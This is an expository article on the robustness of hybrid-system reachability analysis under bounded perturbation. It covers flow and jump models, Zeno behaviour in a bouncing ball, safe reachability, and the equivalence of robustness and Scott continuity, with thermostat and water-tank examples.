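# Robustness of hybrid systems and safe reachability under bounded perturbation

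## What are hybrid systems, reachable states and bounded perturbations?

A hybrid system is a mathematical model whose state changes in two ways: continuously, as a temperature or a speed does, and by sudden switches, as when a relay closes or a ball hits the floor. Engineers use hybrid systems to model machines in which software controls something physical, such as heating systems, disk drives and walking robots. Biologists have used them to model flashing fireflies and heart muscle cells. The usual question about a hybrid system is whether it is safe, meaning that it can never enter a state its designers want to rule out. The answer applies to the model, and the real machine will differ from the model a little because nobody knows the machine's parameters exactly, its sensors err and its clocks drift. The answer is therefore useful in practice only if it still holds under such small differences.

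### Flow and jumps

*Robust Stability and Control for Systems That Combine Continuous-Time and Discrete-Time Dynamics* (Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, 2009) describes a hybrid system by two rules. While the state x is in a flow set C, it may change continuously, with a velocity ẋ from a set F(x). While x is in a jump set D, it may change instantly to a new value x⁺ from a set G(x). F(x) and G(x) often contain one element each, but they contain more when the modeller does not know exactly what will happen. For example, if an unknown force gives a particle an acceleration between a and b, the model allows every value in that interval.

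*Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues, 2017) defines a hybrid system as a pair of relations (F, G) that contain the same information. The flow relation F contains (x, ẋ) if the system may pass through state x with velocity ẋ. The jump relation G contains (x, x⁺) if the system may jump from x to x⁺.

A thermostat fits this form easily. Suppose that it is 10 degrees outdoors and that the heater, left on for ever, would bring the room to 30. The state is a pair (θ, q), where θ is the temperature and q is either "off" or "on". With time in hours, the flow relation F allows

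- θ̇ = −0.1(θ − 10) when q is off and θ ≥ 19,
- θ̇ = −0.1(θ − 30) when q is on and θ ≤ 21,

and the jump relation G allows

- (θ, off) → (θ, on) when θ ≤ 19,
- (θ, on) → (θ, off) when θ ≥ 21.

The mode q stays constant during a flow, and the temperature stays constant during a jump. A room that starts at 20 degrees with the heater off cools at about one degree per hour and reaches 19 after about 63 minutes. At that point F allows no further cooling and G allows a jump to "on". The room then warms to 21 in about two hours, the heater switches off, and the cycle repeats.

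An older formalism, the hybrid automaton, represents the modes as a diagram. In the version of Alur and colleagues (1995), each location of a finite automaton has a law for how the variables evolve and an invariant that must hold while the system stays there. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold before the switch can happen. The first example in Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (1996) is a thermostat. Goebel and colleagues show how to rewrite any hybrid automaton in terms of flows and jumps by making the mode part of the state, as q is above.

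The same approach works for digital control. A digital controller reads the state of the plant (the physical thing under control) every T seconds, computes a control value and holds it until the next reading. The model needs two extra variables, a memory z for the control value and a timer τ. During flow, the plant moves under the constant input z while τ counts up. When τ reaches T, a jump writes a new value into z and resets τ to zero, leaving the plant's state unchanged. The plant and controller act on each other, forming a closed loop that is a hybrid system even if the plant alone has no switches.

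### Reachable states and safety

A trajectory consists of stretches of flow, during which the velocity always agrees with F, joined by jumps that belong to G. Moggi and colleagues (2017) break it into transitions, which are jumps if their duration is zero and stretches of flow if it is positive. The reachable set of a set I of starting states is the smallest set that contains I and that no transition leaves. It includes every state that the system can enter in finitely many transitions, but systems that switch infinitely often in finite time need a more careful definition. The thermostat, started at 20 degrees with the heater off, can reach exactly the temperatures from 19 to 21, in either mode.

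The designer also names a bad set B, which for the room contains every state with a temperature of 18 or below, or 22 or above. The system is safe if the reachable set and the bad set have no state in common. Moggi, Farjudian and Taha (2019) define safety analysis this way in *System Analysis and Robustness*. The thermostat is safe, with a margin of one degree on each side.

A reachability question often has a horizon, a limit on how long the system runs. Elapsed time alone does not identify a point on a hybrid system's trajectory, because several jumps can happen at the same instant. Goebel and colleagues therefore index a trajectory by two numbers, the elapsed time t and the number of jumps so far, j. A horizon may limit t, j or both.

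For most systems, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, but safety can be proved with an enclosure, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If the enclosure contains no bad states, neither does the reachable set. Such an analysis is sound, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe system as safe. For example, if a program encloses the thermostat's temperatures in the interval from 18.2 to 21.8, the interval is wider than the exact range but still proves safety, because it contains no bad temperatures.

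An enclosure can cause false alarms. A program that returned the interval from 17.5 to 22.5 would be just as sound, but the interval overlaps the bad set, so the designer could not conclude anything, even though the thermostat is safe. (Moggi and colleagues call this outcome a false negative, because they count "safe" as the positive answer.) An analysis that always returned the set of all states would be sound but useless. A sound analysis is therefore better when it adds fewer unreachable states. A set that contains only some of the reachable states can show that a system is unsafe, if it meets the bad set, but it can never show that a system is safe.

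### What can deviate from the model

Dreossi and Piazza (2013) argue that the standard reading of a hybrid automaton often leads people to build misleading models, because it assumes perfect knowledge of the real system and infinitely precise measurement.

| What deviates | How a model can express it | In the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A set of starting states instead of one | The room starts somewhere between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees |
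| Dynamics | A range for each velocity or jump | The walls lose heat 5% faster than the model assumes |
| External input | An unknown signal with a known bound | Sunshine adds up to 0.3 degrees per hour |
| Measurement | Switching conditions that read the state plus an error | The sensor is wrong by up to half a degree |
| Switching time | Wider guards, drifting clocks or a delay | The heater responds six minutes late |
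| Computer arithmetic | Intervals instead of real numbers | The number 0.1 has no exact binary form |

These perturbations reduce the safety margin by different amounts. With the sensor error, the room cools to 18.5 degrees before the heater starts and warms to 21.5 before it stops, which removes half of the margin. The heater's delay removes less than a tenth of a degree. Starting the room half a degree higher or lower doesn't change the reachable set, since the room passes through those temperatures anyway.

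Moggi, Farjudian and Taha regard imprecision in measurement and arithmetic as unavoidable wherever quantities are continuous. An instrument gives x only up to some error ε, and a computer gives it only as an interval between two numbers it can store. A controller therefore cannot test for exact equality. In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) point out that checking whether a real variable equals zero would mean checking infinitely many decimal places. They suggest modelling the test with a tolerance instead, such as 0.1 either way.

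A separate literature studies timing using timed automata, which are hybrid systems whose only continuous variables are clocks. The clocks all run at rate one, and a jump may reset them to zero. In *Robustness in Timed Automata*, Bouyer, Markey and Sankur point out that this ideal model reacts infinitely often, reads its clocks exactly and communicates without delay, while a real processor does none of these. They represent the difference by enlarging every guard by δ, so that a jump allowed when x ≤ 2 becomes allowed when x ≤ 2 + δ. *Robust safety of timed automata* (De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, 2008) enlarges the guards and also lets the clocks drift.

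One general way to model bounded perturbations is the ε-perturbed system, defined in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001). If the exact system moves in steps, x := f(x), the perturbed system allows every sequence in which each new state is less than ε away from f of the previous state. For example, if f halves its input and ε is 0.1, the state 1 can move to any number strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the exact system follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x), the perturbed system allows every path with ‖ẋ − f(x)‖ < ε. The deviation can change from moment to moment, and the model assigns it no probabilities, so a safety claim must hold for every allowed deviation.

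Because the deviation recurs at every step, it can build up. If the halving map starts at 0, the first error moves the state by less than ε. Each later step halves the accumulated error before adding a new one, so the total always stays below 2ε. The map that leaves x unchanged stays at 0 when computed exactly, but under perturbation its state can move by almost ε per step and reach any number after enough steps.

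The second construction is δ-fattening, which enlarges a set by adding all points within distance δ of it. Fattening the temperature interval from 19 to 21 by 0.5 gives the interval from 18.5 to 21.5. Moggi, Farjudian and Taha use δ-fattening to measure how imprecise an enclosure is. An enclosure is imprecise by at most δ if it fits inside the δ-fattening of the true set. They also note that F and G are sets of pairs, so one can fatten the system as well as its states. A fattened flow relation allows slightly wrong velocities, as the ε-perturbed system does, and also allows flow slightly beyond the boundary where the exact system would have to stop or switch.

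Perturbing a system and then computing its reachable set can give a much larger set than computing the reachable set first and then enlarging it. For the map that leaves x where it is, enlarging the reachable set gives a small interval around 0, while perturbing the map gives the whole line. The result also depends on which part of the system is perturbed. The 2017 paper by Moggi and colleagues gives the example of a ball that loses no energy when it bounces and is kicked upwards at a fixed speed if it ever comes to rest. A slight change in the ball's starting speed only slightly changes how high it bounces. But if each bounce loses even an arbitrarily small amount of energy, the ball can stop after enough bounces. It is then kicked, and from there it can pass through every energy level from zero up to the energy of the kick.

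### How large a perturbation?

A system is safe under perturbation if it avoids the bad set under all deviations up to a size δ. Some papers fix δ in advance, while others require only that some δ greater than zero works, however small.

For the thermostat, one can answer both questions by hand. If the rate of heating or cooling can deviate by less than ε degrees per hour and the switches stay exact, the room is safe for every ε up to 1.2 and unsafe beyond that. This is because the room loses 1.2 degrees per hour at 22 degrees with the heater off and gains 1.2 at 18 degrees with the heater on, so only a larger deviation can push the temperature across either line.

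Bouyer and colleagues describe a timed automaton in which any enlargement of the guards, however small, makes a new location reachable. The automaton has two clocks, x and y, and a loop of two jumps. The system can enter the final location only when x = 0 and y = 2. With exact guards, the value of x on entering the loop never decreases from one lap to the next, and the final location is unreachable. If the guards are enlarged by δ, the first jump can come δ too early and the second δ too late, so a lap that begins with x = 1 can end with x = 1 − 2δ. After roughly 1/(2δ) laps, x is close enough to zero for the system to reach the final location. This takes about 50 laps when δ = 0.01, and a more accurate clock only increases that number.

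The two questions are connected because a smaller perturbation allows fewer trajectories. A system that is safe at some positive size is therefore also safe at every smaller one. Bouyer and colleagues describe this as "faster is better", meaning that a program that runs correctly on one processor will stay correct on a faster one. A system that fails at every positive size fails at whatever size an engineer chooses. But a system that tolerates some perturbation may not tolerate the perturbation it meets in practice. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012), which builds on a noise model by the computer scientist Martin Fränzle, divides automata into robust and fragile ones and argues that only a robust automaton is a reliable model, since real systems are always noisy. This is convincing as a claim that robustness is necessary, but robustness is not sufficient, because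 the tolerated δ might be a billionth of a degree.

The methods differ in the same way. Abou El Wafa and Platzer contrast techniques that accept an explicit error δ in their answers with their own, which has no δ. They allow only claims that stay true under sufficiently small changes. For example, x > 0 is allowed because if it holds at x = 1, it also holds nearby. They exclude −x² ≥ x² because it holds only at x = 0.

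The time horizon can change the answer to the second question. Under every positive ε, the map that leaves x unchanged can reach 1 from 0 if it may run forever. If it runs for only N steps, it stays below 1 as long as ε is at most 1/N. *Solutions and Reachable Sets of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021) contains a general theorem of this type. Under some regularity conditions, the states that the perturbed system can occupy at a fixed time T after a fixed number of jumps J converge to those of the exact system as the perturbation shrinks to zero. One condition is that the trajectories concerned neither jump nor end at exactly T. A falling ball shows why this condition is needed. Dropped from height h, the ball reaches the ground at a certain time T, before it has bounced. Dropped from slightly lower, it has already bounced by time T, so it has no state at time T with zero bounces.

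### Robust systems and robust analyses

The word "robust" can describe a system or a method for analysing one. Asarin and Bouajjani apply it to systems. They call a system robust if, for every pair of points (x, y), the exact system can get from x to y whenever the ε-perturbed system can do so for every ε > 0. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, uses nearly the same definition, but counts y as reached once a path comes within ε of it. Both definitions are strict because they cover every pair, and even the halving map fails them. Starting from 1, the exact map visits 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on but never reaches 0, while the perturbed map can reach 0 for any ε > 0. If 0 is not a bad state, this failure does not affect safety.

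Moggi and colleagues apply the word "robust" to analyses. An analysis takes a set of starting states and returns an enclosure, and it is robust if a slightly larger input gives only a slightly larger output. Their simplest example is a quantity m that grows at the rate ṁ = m until it reaches a ceiling M. If m starts at exactly 0, it stays there, so an exact analysis returns only 0. If the input is an interval from 0 to any positive value, however small, the same analysis returns everything from 0 to M, so it is not robust. A cruder analysis always returns all values from the lowest starting value up to M. For the input 0, its output includes states that the exact system never enters, but the output no longer jumps when the input grows slightly. This second analysis is robust and sound, although the system is not robust in Asarin and Bouajjani's sense.

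## How can the usual definition of reachability miss states?

The usual definition of the reachable set, based on transitions, comes from the theory of discrete systems, such as computer programs, whose state changes one step at a time. A program takes finitely many steps in a finite time, so every state it can enter is finitely many steps from the start. But a hybrid system can jump infinitely often in a finite time, and the definition misses the states it enters after that. *Safe & robust reachability analysis of hybrid systems* (Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of their 2017 paper, demonstrates this with a bouncing ball and proposes a definition that includes the missing states.

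### A ball that stops after infinitely many bounces

The ball's state is its height h and its upward velocity v. The paper sets gravity to 1 and leaves two numbers open, the share of speed that survives a bounce and the speed of a kick. With one half and 3 for these, the rules are:

- flight: ḣ = v and v̇ = −1 while h > 0,
- bounce: (0, v) → (0, −v/2) when v < 0,
- kick: (0, 0) → (0, 3).

A ball that leaves the ground at speed u rises to a height of u²/2 and lands at speed u after 2u units of time. If it starts at speed 1, its flights are as follows.

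| Flight | Starts at time | Initial speed | Duration | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| First after the kick | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The durations 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 4. At time 4 the ball has bounced infinitely often and lies still on the ground, where the kick rule applies. The ball then passes height 1 at about time 4.35 and reaches height 4.5 at time 7. If the bad set contains all heights of 1 or more, the system is unsafe.

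The usual definition gives the opposite answer, and a short argument about energy proves it. Let E = h + v²/2, and let S be the set of states with h ≥ 0 and 0 < E ≤ 1/2. The starting state is in S, since its energy is exactly 1/2. Flight does not change E, because the rate of change is v + v·(−1) = 0. A bounce divides E by four, which leaves it positive. The kick applies only at (0, 0), where E = 0, and that state is outside S. So no transition leaves S. Since the usual reachable set is the smallest such set containing the start, it lies inside S, where no height exceeds 0.5. (Moggi and colleagues use only the condition E > 0, which is enough to exclude the state of rest. The upper bound on E adds the limit on height.)

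An analyst who relied on this definition would certify that the ball stays below height 1. Every step of the proof would be correct, but the analyst would have mistaken "reachable in finitely many transitions" for "reachable in finite time".

### Zeno behaviour

Zeno behaviour means infinitely many jumps in a finite time. Moggi and colleagues define it as an infinite sequence of transitions, each starting where the last one ended, in which the durations have a finite sum and infinitely many of the transitions are jumps. Without the requirement of infinitely many jumps, a single flight cut into ever shorter pieces would also count.

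The sum of the durations is the Zeno time. A Zeno point is a state to which the sequence comes arbitrarily close infinitely often. The ball has Zeno time 4 and one Zeno point, the state of rest (0, 0). Other systems have several Zeno points, for example when the mode keeps alternating, and some have none. Johansson's lecture notes *Zeno Hybrid Automata* point out that the state may grow without bound as the Zeno time approaches.

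Trajectories indexed by time and number of jumps still miss these states. Every point on such a trajectory has a finite jump count, but the ball makes infinitely many jumps before time 4, so its trajectory has no point at time 4 or later. *Prolongation and stability of Zeno solutions to hybrid dynamical systems* (2015) therefore defines extended solutions, which restart from a limit point. For mechanical systems, there is a physical reason to do this. According to *A Hybrid Systems Model for Simple Manipulation and Self-Manipulation Systems* (2015), a large class of mechanical systems with contact has a unique motion for all time, and their Zeno executions converge to a single state from which that motion continues. This is not guaranteed for hybrid systems in general.

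### Safe reachability

Moggi and colleagues define the safe reachable set as the smallest *closed* set that contains the starting states and that no transition leaves. The usual definition is the same except that it doesn't require the set to be closed. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included is closed. If 0 is removed, the interval is no longer closed, because it still contains 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on but not their limit, 0. The safe reachable set always exists. It is the intersection of all closed sets that contain the starting states and that no transition leaves.

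For the ball, the set must contain the states just after each bounce, (0, 1/2), (0, 1/4), (0, 1/8) and so on. These converge to (0, 0), so a closed set must also contain (0, 0). The kick takes the ball from there to (0, 3), and the ball then rises to height 4.5, so the false certificate disappears. The added states are exactly those that the ball passes through from time 4 onwards, so none are spurious.

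The same set must be closed under transitions and contain its limits, because a newly added limit may allow new transitions, which may have new limits. Computing the usual reachable set and adding its limits afterwards would include the state of rest but miss the kick, so the greatest height would still be 0.5. Moggi and colleagues construct a system in which one Zeno behaviour leads into another any number of times in a row.

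If states are isolated from one another, as in a computer program, every set of states is closed, so the two definitions agree. They also agree for the thermostat, because its reachable temperatures form a closed interval in each mode.

### The price

The new definition can include states that the system never reaches. In the paper's example, a quantity m decays at the rate ṁ = −m while it is positive and jumps to a level M if it reaches exactly 0. Suppose m starts at 1 and M is 2. Then m equals e^(−t) at time t, which is always positive, so the jump never happens and m takes only the values above 0 and up to 1. But these values come arbitrarily close to 0, so the safe reachable set contains 0. This allows the jump to 2, and the set becomes the whole interval from 0 to 2. If values above 1.5 are bad, the analysis will wrongly classify the system as unsafe.

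The ball and the decaying quantity both approach a limit, but the ball reaches it at time 4 and the quantity never does. Moggi and colleagues also define "safe evolution", which distinguishes the two cases by applying the same closure to pairs of a time and a state. The ball's pairs converge to time 4 and the state of rest, so safe evolution still includes the kick. The pairs (t, e^(−t)) do not converge, because t grows without bound, so safe evolution excludes 0 and the refill. Including time adds a dimension to the analysis.

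A clock does not remove every spurious state. Suppose a system can jump from 2 to any number x ≥ 2, then from x to 1/x, and also from 0 to 1. Starting at 2, it can get arbitrarily close to 0 in two jumps but can never reach it. The jumps take no time, so the clock reads the same throughout, and both safe definitions add 0 and then 1.

The alarm about the refill is false for the model, but it would be correct for a device built by an engineer. The engineer could not test for exact equality, so would make the refill start below some small threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, it would start after about 6.9 units of time.

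### Is Zeno behaviour only an artefact?

People often object that none of this applies to real machines. Johansson writes that physical systems are "of course, not Zeno" and that the phenomenon often comes from too much abstraction. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* (2026) agrees, and notes that many works simply assume that it does not occur. The objection is right about the physics. If the ball's heights are in metres, its rebound after the tenth bounce is half a micrometre high, and by then it no longer makes sense to speak of separate bounces.

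The infinite number of bounces is the only unrealistic part of the example. A real ball comes to rest, and a real machine built to kick a resting ball would then kick it. The usual definition includes the unrealistic bounces but omits the kick that follows them. Assuming that Zeno behaviour does not occur does not help, because the assumption is false for this model and a proof that relies on it does not apply to the ball.

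Zeno behaviour can also come from a controller. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, describe two leaking water tanks fed by one pipe. The controller is meant to keep each tank above a threshold, and it turns the pipe to whichever tank has fallen to its threshold. In Johansson's numbers, the tanks lose 2 and 3 units of water per unit of time, the pipe supplies 4, both thresholds are 1 and both tanks start at 2. Because more water flows out than in, at least one real tank would eventually fall below its threshold, but neither does in the model. The pipe switches ever faster, at times 0.33, 1.17, 1.44, 1.72, 1.81 and so on, and the switching times converge to 2, when both tanks stand at 1. No execution continues past that time, so every reachable state meets the controller's goal.

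Safe reachability does not detect this failure. It adds the state in which both tanks are at 1, but from there the model allows only more switching and no flow. Closure can recover only behaviour written into the model, and the tanks' model, unlike the ball's, has no rule for what happens at the Zeno point.

Zheng, Lee and Ames (2006), in *Beyond Zeno*, therefore treat Zeno behaviour as a sign that a model is incomplete, and add an explicit mode for what happens next. For the tanks, they suggest a mode in which each tank gets half of the inflow. With the numbers above, the first tank then stays level and the second falls by 1 per unit of time, passing below its threshold. The equal split is a modelling choice, but the total falls under any split, so at least one tank would still drop below its threshold.

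### What an analyst can do

The first task is to find out whether the model can be Zeno. Johansson proves that a hybrid automaton cannot be Zeno if its diagram of modes has no cycle. The thermostat's diagram has a cycle, but the room needs about two hours to move between the switching temperatures, so the thermostat cannot switch infinitely many times in finite time. No simple test covers every case, and in 2006 Zheng and colleagues reported that no general necessary and sufficient condition was known for systems with nontrivial dynamics.

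If Zeno behaviour is possible, the analyst can complete the model as above or regularise it, which means changing it so that jumps can no longer accumulate. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) suggests a threshold on the size of a bounce. If the ball counts as resting once its rebound speed is below 0.01, it stops at the seventh bounce, at time 3.97 instead of 4. The kick is then the fifteenth transition, so even the usual definition includes it. Another method is to require a minimum time between jumps. Zheng and colleagues object that different regularisations can produce different behaviour after the Zeno time, and that the added short time scale can slow simulation. *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) also notes that the convergence proofs for one earlier method cover only Zeno executions that accumulate at a single point. A regularised model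 is therefore safer when the verdict stays the same across several thresholds or delays.

The choice of software also matters. Konečný, Taha and colleagues (2016), in *Enclosing the behavior of a hybrid automaton*, tried a bouncing ball in five simulation tools. When they wrote the bounce condition as an exact equality, the ball fell through the floor in most of the tools. Among the verification tools they reviewed, KeYmaera worked on the assumption that the model had no Zeno behaviour, and Flow* required the user to set a maximum number of jumps. Any such maximum ends the analysis of the ball before time 4.

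Their method encloses the states over a short interval of time without counting the bounces in it. The program computes a box that contains every state possible before any bounce, another for the states after one bounce, and so on. It stops once a new box fits inside an earlier one, because further bounces cannot then reach states outside the boxes already computed. The resulting enclosure covers any number of bounces, including infinitely many, and continues past the Zeno point if the model has a rule for what happens there. Konečný and colleagues got tighter enclosures by adding the ball's energy as an extra, logically redundant variable. The method fails if no new box fits inside an earlier one before the program reaches a preset limit.

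## When is a reachability analysis robust?

Safe reachability returns every state that a system can enter in finite time, provided the starting set is exact. But an engineer knows the starting set only up to some error. If a tiny enlargement of that set makes the result much larger, the original result is unreliable for the actual machine, even though it is correct for the model.

### The definition

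Moggi and colleagues treat an analysis as a function A that takes a closed set of starting states and returns a closed set of states. They require A to be monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Reachability is monotone because extra starting states can only add reachable states. The restriction to closed sets loses nothing when measurements are imprecise. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 has the same δ-fattening with or without its end points, for every δ > 0, so no instrument with a positive error can distinguish the two.

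Write C_δ for the δ-fattening of C. The analysis A is robust at C if

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that A(C_δ) ⊆ A(C)_ε.

For any output growth ε > 0 that the engineer will accept, there is a δ > 0 such that an input error of at most δ keeps the growth within ε. A is robust if this holds at every closed set C. The definition limits only growth, so if the true starting set is smaller than C, A(C) may be much too large, but it is still sound.

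Moggi and colleagues (2019) use three simple cases of a ball at rest. In each case, a ball that starts exactly at rest stays where it is, so the reachable set is a single state. On top of a hill, a small displacement sends the ball far away, so reachability is not robust. At the bottom of a valley, a slightly displaced ball stays close by, so reachability is robust. On level ground without friction, reachability is robust to an error in position, which leaves the ball at rest nearby, but not to an error in speed, which lets it roll forever.

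If any two distinct states of a computer program are at least distance 1 apart, every analysis of the program is robust, because fattening a set of states by 0.5 adds nothing. Moggi and colleagues give this as one reason why people who verify software have mostly overlooked robustness. When the output is only a verdict, "safe" or "possibly unsafe", it cannot change by a small amount, so robustness means that the verdict stays the same under all sufficiently small fattenings of the input.

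### A quantity that grows from almost nothing

When the quantity that grows at the rate ẋ = x has a ceiling of 1, exact reachability gives A({0}) = {0}, but A([0, δ]) = [0, 1] for every positive δ. For ε = 0.5, robustness would require [0, 1] to fit inside [0, 0.5], so the analysis is not robust at {0}. It is robust at {0.5}, where enlarging the initial set by a small δ only changes the output from [0.5, 1] to [0.5 − δ, 1]. The system has no jumps, so switching does not cause the failure at {0}.

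From a positive start x₀, x grows to x₀eᵗ at time t, so a start of one millionth takes about 13.8 units of time to reach 1, and a start of one billionth takes about 20.7. If the analysis has a fixed horizon T, the starting interval [0, δ] leads at most to [0, δeᵀ], so δ = εe^(−T) satisfies the definition. A fixed horizon therefore restores robustness here, but the tolerated error shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. To keep x below 0.01, the start must be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a horizon of 10 and to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a horizon of 20.

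Limiting the time horizon does not make reachability analysis robust for every system. Suppose x never flows but may jump to 1 whenever x > 0. The system cannot jump from 0, but if the initial set {0} is enlarged to [0, δ] for any δ > 0, it can reach 1 in a single jump, which takes no time.

### Scott continuity

Robustness is closely related to a notion of continuity that the logician Dana Scott and others developed for the theory of computation. It is based on ordering sets by information. A smaller set of possible states carries more information, just as "the temperature is between 19 and 20 degrees" is more informative than "the temperature is between 15 and 25 degrees". Moggi and colleagues therefore write C′ ≤ C when C′ contains C, which reverses the usual order by inclusion. The set of all states is the least element because it carries no information, and an enclosure of a set always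 lies below that set.

Now suppose that someone measures the starting state more and more accurately. The measurements give closed sets C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ C₃ ⊇ …, and all of them together place the state in the intersection of these sets. An analysis A is Scott continuous if

A(C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ ∩ …) = A(C₁) ∩ A(C₂) ∩ A(C₃) ∩ …

for every such shrinking sequence. Analysing ever better approximations of the input must then narrow the output down to the exact result, with nothing left over. (The general definition uses families of sets in which any two members have a common subset in the family, but on compact metric spaces sequences are enough.)

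Monotonicity ensures that the left side lies inside the right side. The reverse inclusion can fail, as it does for the growing quantity. The intervals [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4], [0, 1/8] and so on shrink to {0}, from which only 0 is reachable. But each interval gives the output [0, 1], so the intersection of the outputs is also [0, 1].

### Why the two notions coincide on compact spaces

Moggi and colleagues proved that if the input and output spaces are compact metric spaces, an analysis is robust exactly when it is Scott continuous. A metric space is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. In ordinary n-dimensional space, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones.

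A short proof uses the fact that, in a compact space, if nested closed sets Cₙ shrink to C, then for every δ > 0 some Cₙ lies inside C_δ. Otherwise each Cₙ would contain a point more than δ from C. By compactness, a subsequence of these points would converge to a limit p. Since the sets are nested and closed, p would belong to all of them and therefore to C, yet p would also be at least δ from C.

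Suppose A is robust and the sets Cₙ shrink to C. Given ε, robustness provides a δ with A(C_δ) ⊆ A(C)_ε. By the fact above, some Cₙ lies inside C_δ, so A(Cₙ) lies inside A(C)_ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the intersection of the sets A(Cₙ) lies inside A(C), so A is Scott continuous.

Conversely, suppose that A is Scott continuous. The fattenings of C by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink to C, so their outputs shrink to A(C). By the same fact, applied to the output space, one of these outputs lies inside A(C)_ε, as the definition of robustness requires.

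The original proof compares topologies on the set of closed sets. In the *robust topology*, a collection of closed sets is open if, for every set C it contains, there is a δ > 0 such that it also contains every closed set whose points are all less than δ away from C. The robust analyses are exactly the maps that are continuous in this topology. In general the robust topology depends on the metric, but on a compact space it equals the Scott topology, which depends only on the order. So on a compact space, a robust analysis stays robust under any other metric with the same convergent sequences.

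### The best robust approximation

An analysis that is not robust can be replaced by a coarser one that is. The *best robust approximation* of A, written A□, is the tightest robust analysis whose output always contains the output of A. In 2019, Moggi and colleagues proved that every monotone analysis has one if the output space is compact, and that

A□(C) = the intersection of A(C_δ) over all δ > 0.

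To compute A□(C) from this formula, we enlarge the starting set by δ, analyse the enlarged set, and keep only the states that are in the output for every δ > 0.

No robust analysis that encloses A can be tighter than A□. If A′ is robust and encloses A, then A′(C) equals the intersection of the sets A′(C_δ). Each of these sets contains A(C_δ), so A′(C) contains A□(C).

The last step is to show that A□ is robust. By compactness, for every ε there is a δ such that A(C_δ) lies inside A□(C)_ε. Fattening C by δ/3 twice gives a set inside C_δ, so A□(C_{δ/3}) also lies inside A□(C)_ε.

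For the growing quantity, the cruder analysis A□ returns every value from the smallest starting value up to the ceiling. Its output is too large at {0} but exact at {0.5}. A□ loses precision only at inputs where the exact analysis is fragile.

The formula also links robustness to safety margins, because if the bad set is closed, A□(C) avoids it exactly when A(C_δ) avoids it for some δ > 0. The best robust approximation therefore certifies the starting sets that are safe with some positive margin, but it does not show how large the margin is.

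### What a program can compute

A computation uses only a finite amount of information at each finite stage. For this reason, *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017) describes continuity as necessary, though not sufficient, for computability. *Robustness, Scott continuity, and computability* (Farjudian and Moggi, 2023) applies this to system analysis, using a 1977 definition of computability under which every computable map is Scott continuous. It follows that every computable analysis on a compact space is robust.

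The growing quantity shows why. Suppose that a program receives the starting value as a sequence of intervals [0, 1/2], [0, 1/4], [0, 1/8] and so on. To return the exact result {0}, it would have to exclude the state 1 at some stage. But the last interval it had read would still contain positive starting values from which the quantity reaches 1, so excluding 1 would be unsound, however long the program had run. A program that receives the formula x = 0 instead does not have this problem, because the formula is a finite and exact description of the starting value.

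Computing A□ looks more promising. On a compact subset of n-dimensional space, A□(C) is the intersection of A(b) over all sets b that contain C in their interior and are finite unions of boxes with rational corners. There are only countably many such unions, so a program could work through them, provided that it could enclose A(b) for each. In 2018, Moggi and colleagues left open whether the best robust approximation of safe reachability is computable. Farjudian and Moggi note that a best Scott-continuous approximation always exists but a best computable one may not, so they work with the larger class of Scott-continuous approximations.

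### Four sets of reachable states

An analysis can take the flow and jump relations F and G as input as well as the starting set, and one can fatten all three. Robustness to errors in the system is a stronger requirement than robustness to errors in the starting set alone. For the map that leaves every real number unchanged, reachability is robust to errors in the starting set but not in the map. If the map is defined only at whole numbers, the analysis is robust to both, because small errors cannot carry the state from one number to the next. Moggi and colleagues conclude that an analysis is often robust at some inputs but rarely at all of them.

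The 2018 paper compares four sets, each of which contains the one before it:

- the states that the system can reach in finitely many transitions,
- the safe reachable set,
- its best approximation that is robust to errors in the start,
- its best approximation that is robust to errors in the start and the system.

The table gives these sets for the growing quantity, a decaying quantity that refills to 1 when it reaches 0, and the bouncing ball from the previous section. The ball starts at speed 1, and if it stops, a kick restarts it at speed 3. For the ball, the table lists energies, h + v²/2. The kick gives it an energy of 4.5.

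| System and start | Finitely many transitions | Safe | Robust to start | Robust to start and system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from 0 | only 0 | only 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Growth from 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Decay from 0.5 | above 0, up to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Ball that keeps half its speed at a bounce | 0.5, 0.125, 0.031, … | also 0, 4.5, 1.125, 0.281, … | same as safe | same as safe |
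| Ball that keeps all its speed | only 0.5 | only 0.5 | only 0.5 | 0 to 4.5 |

Making the analysis robust loses no precision for the ball that keeps half its speed at each bounce. The bounces shrink so quickly that small errors in them do not accumulate, and safe reachability has already added the state of rest and the kick.

### The elastic ball

An elastic ball keeps all its speed when it bounces. Its safe reachability is robust to errors in the initial state but not to small losses of speed at the bounces, which can bring the ball to rest and so lead to the kick. If each bounce can reduce the speed by up to δ = 0.001, the ball can stop after 1,000 bounces, or about 1,000 units of time. A smaller δ only delays the kick, so the robust analysis must include every energy from 0 to 4.5.

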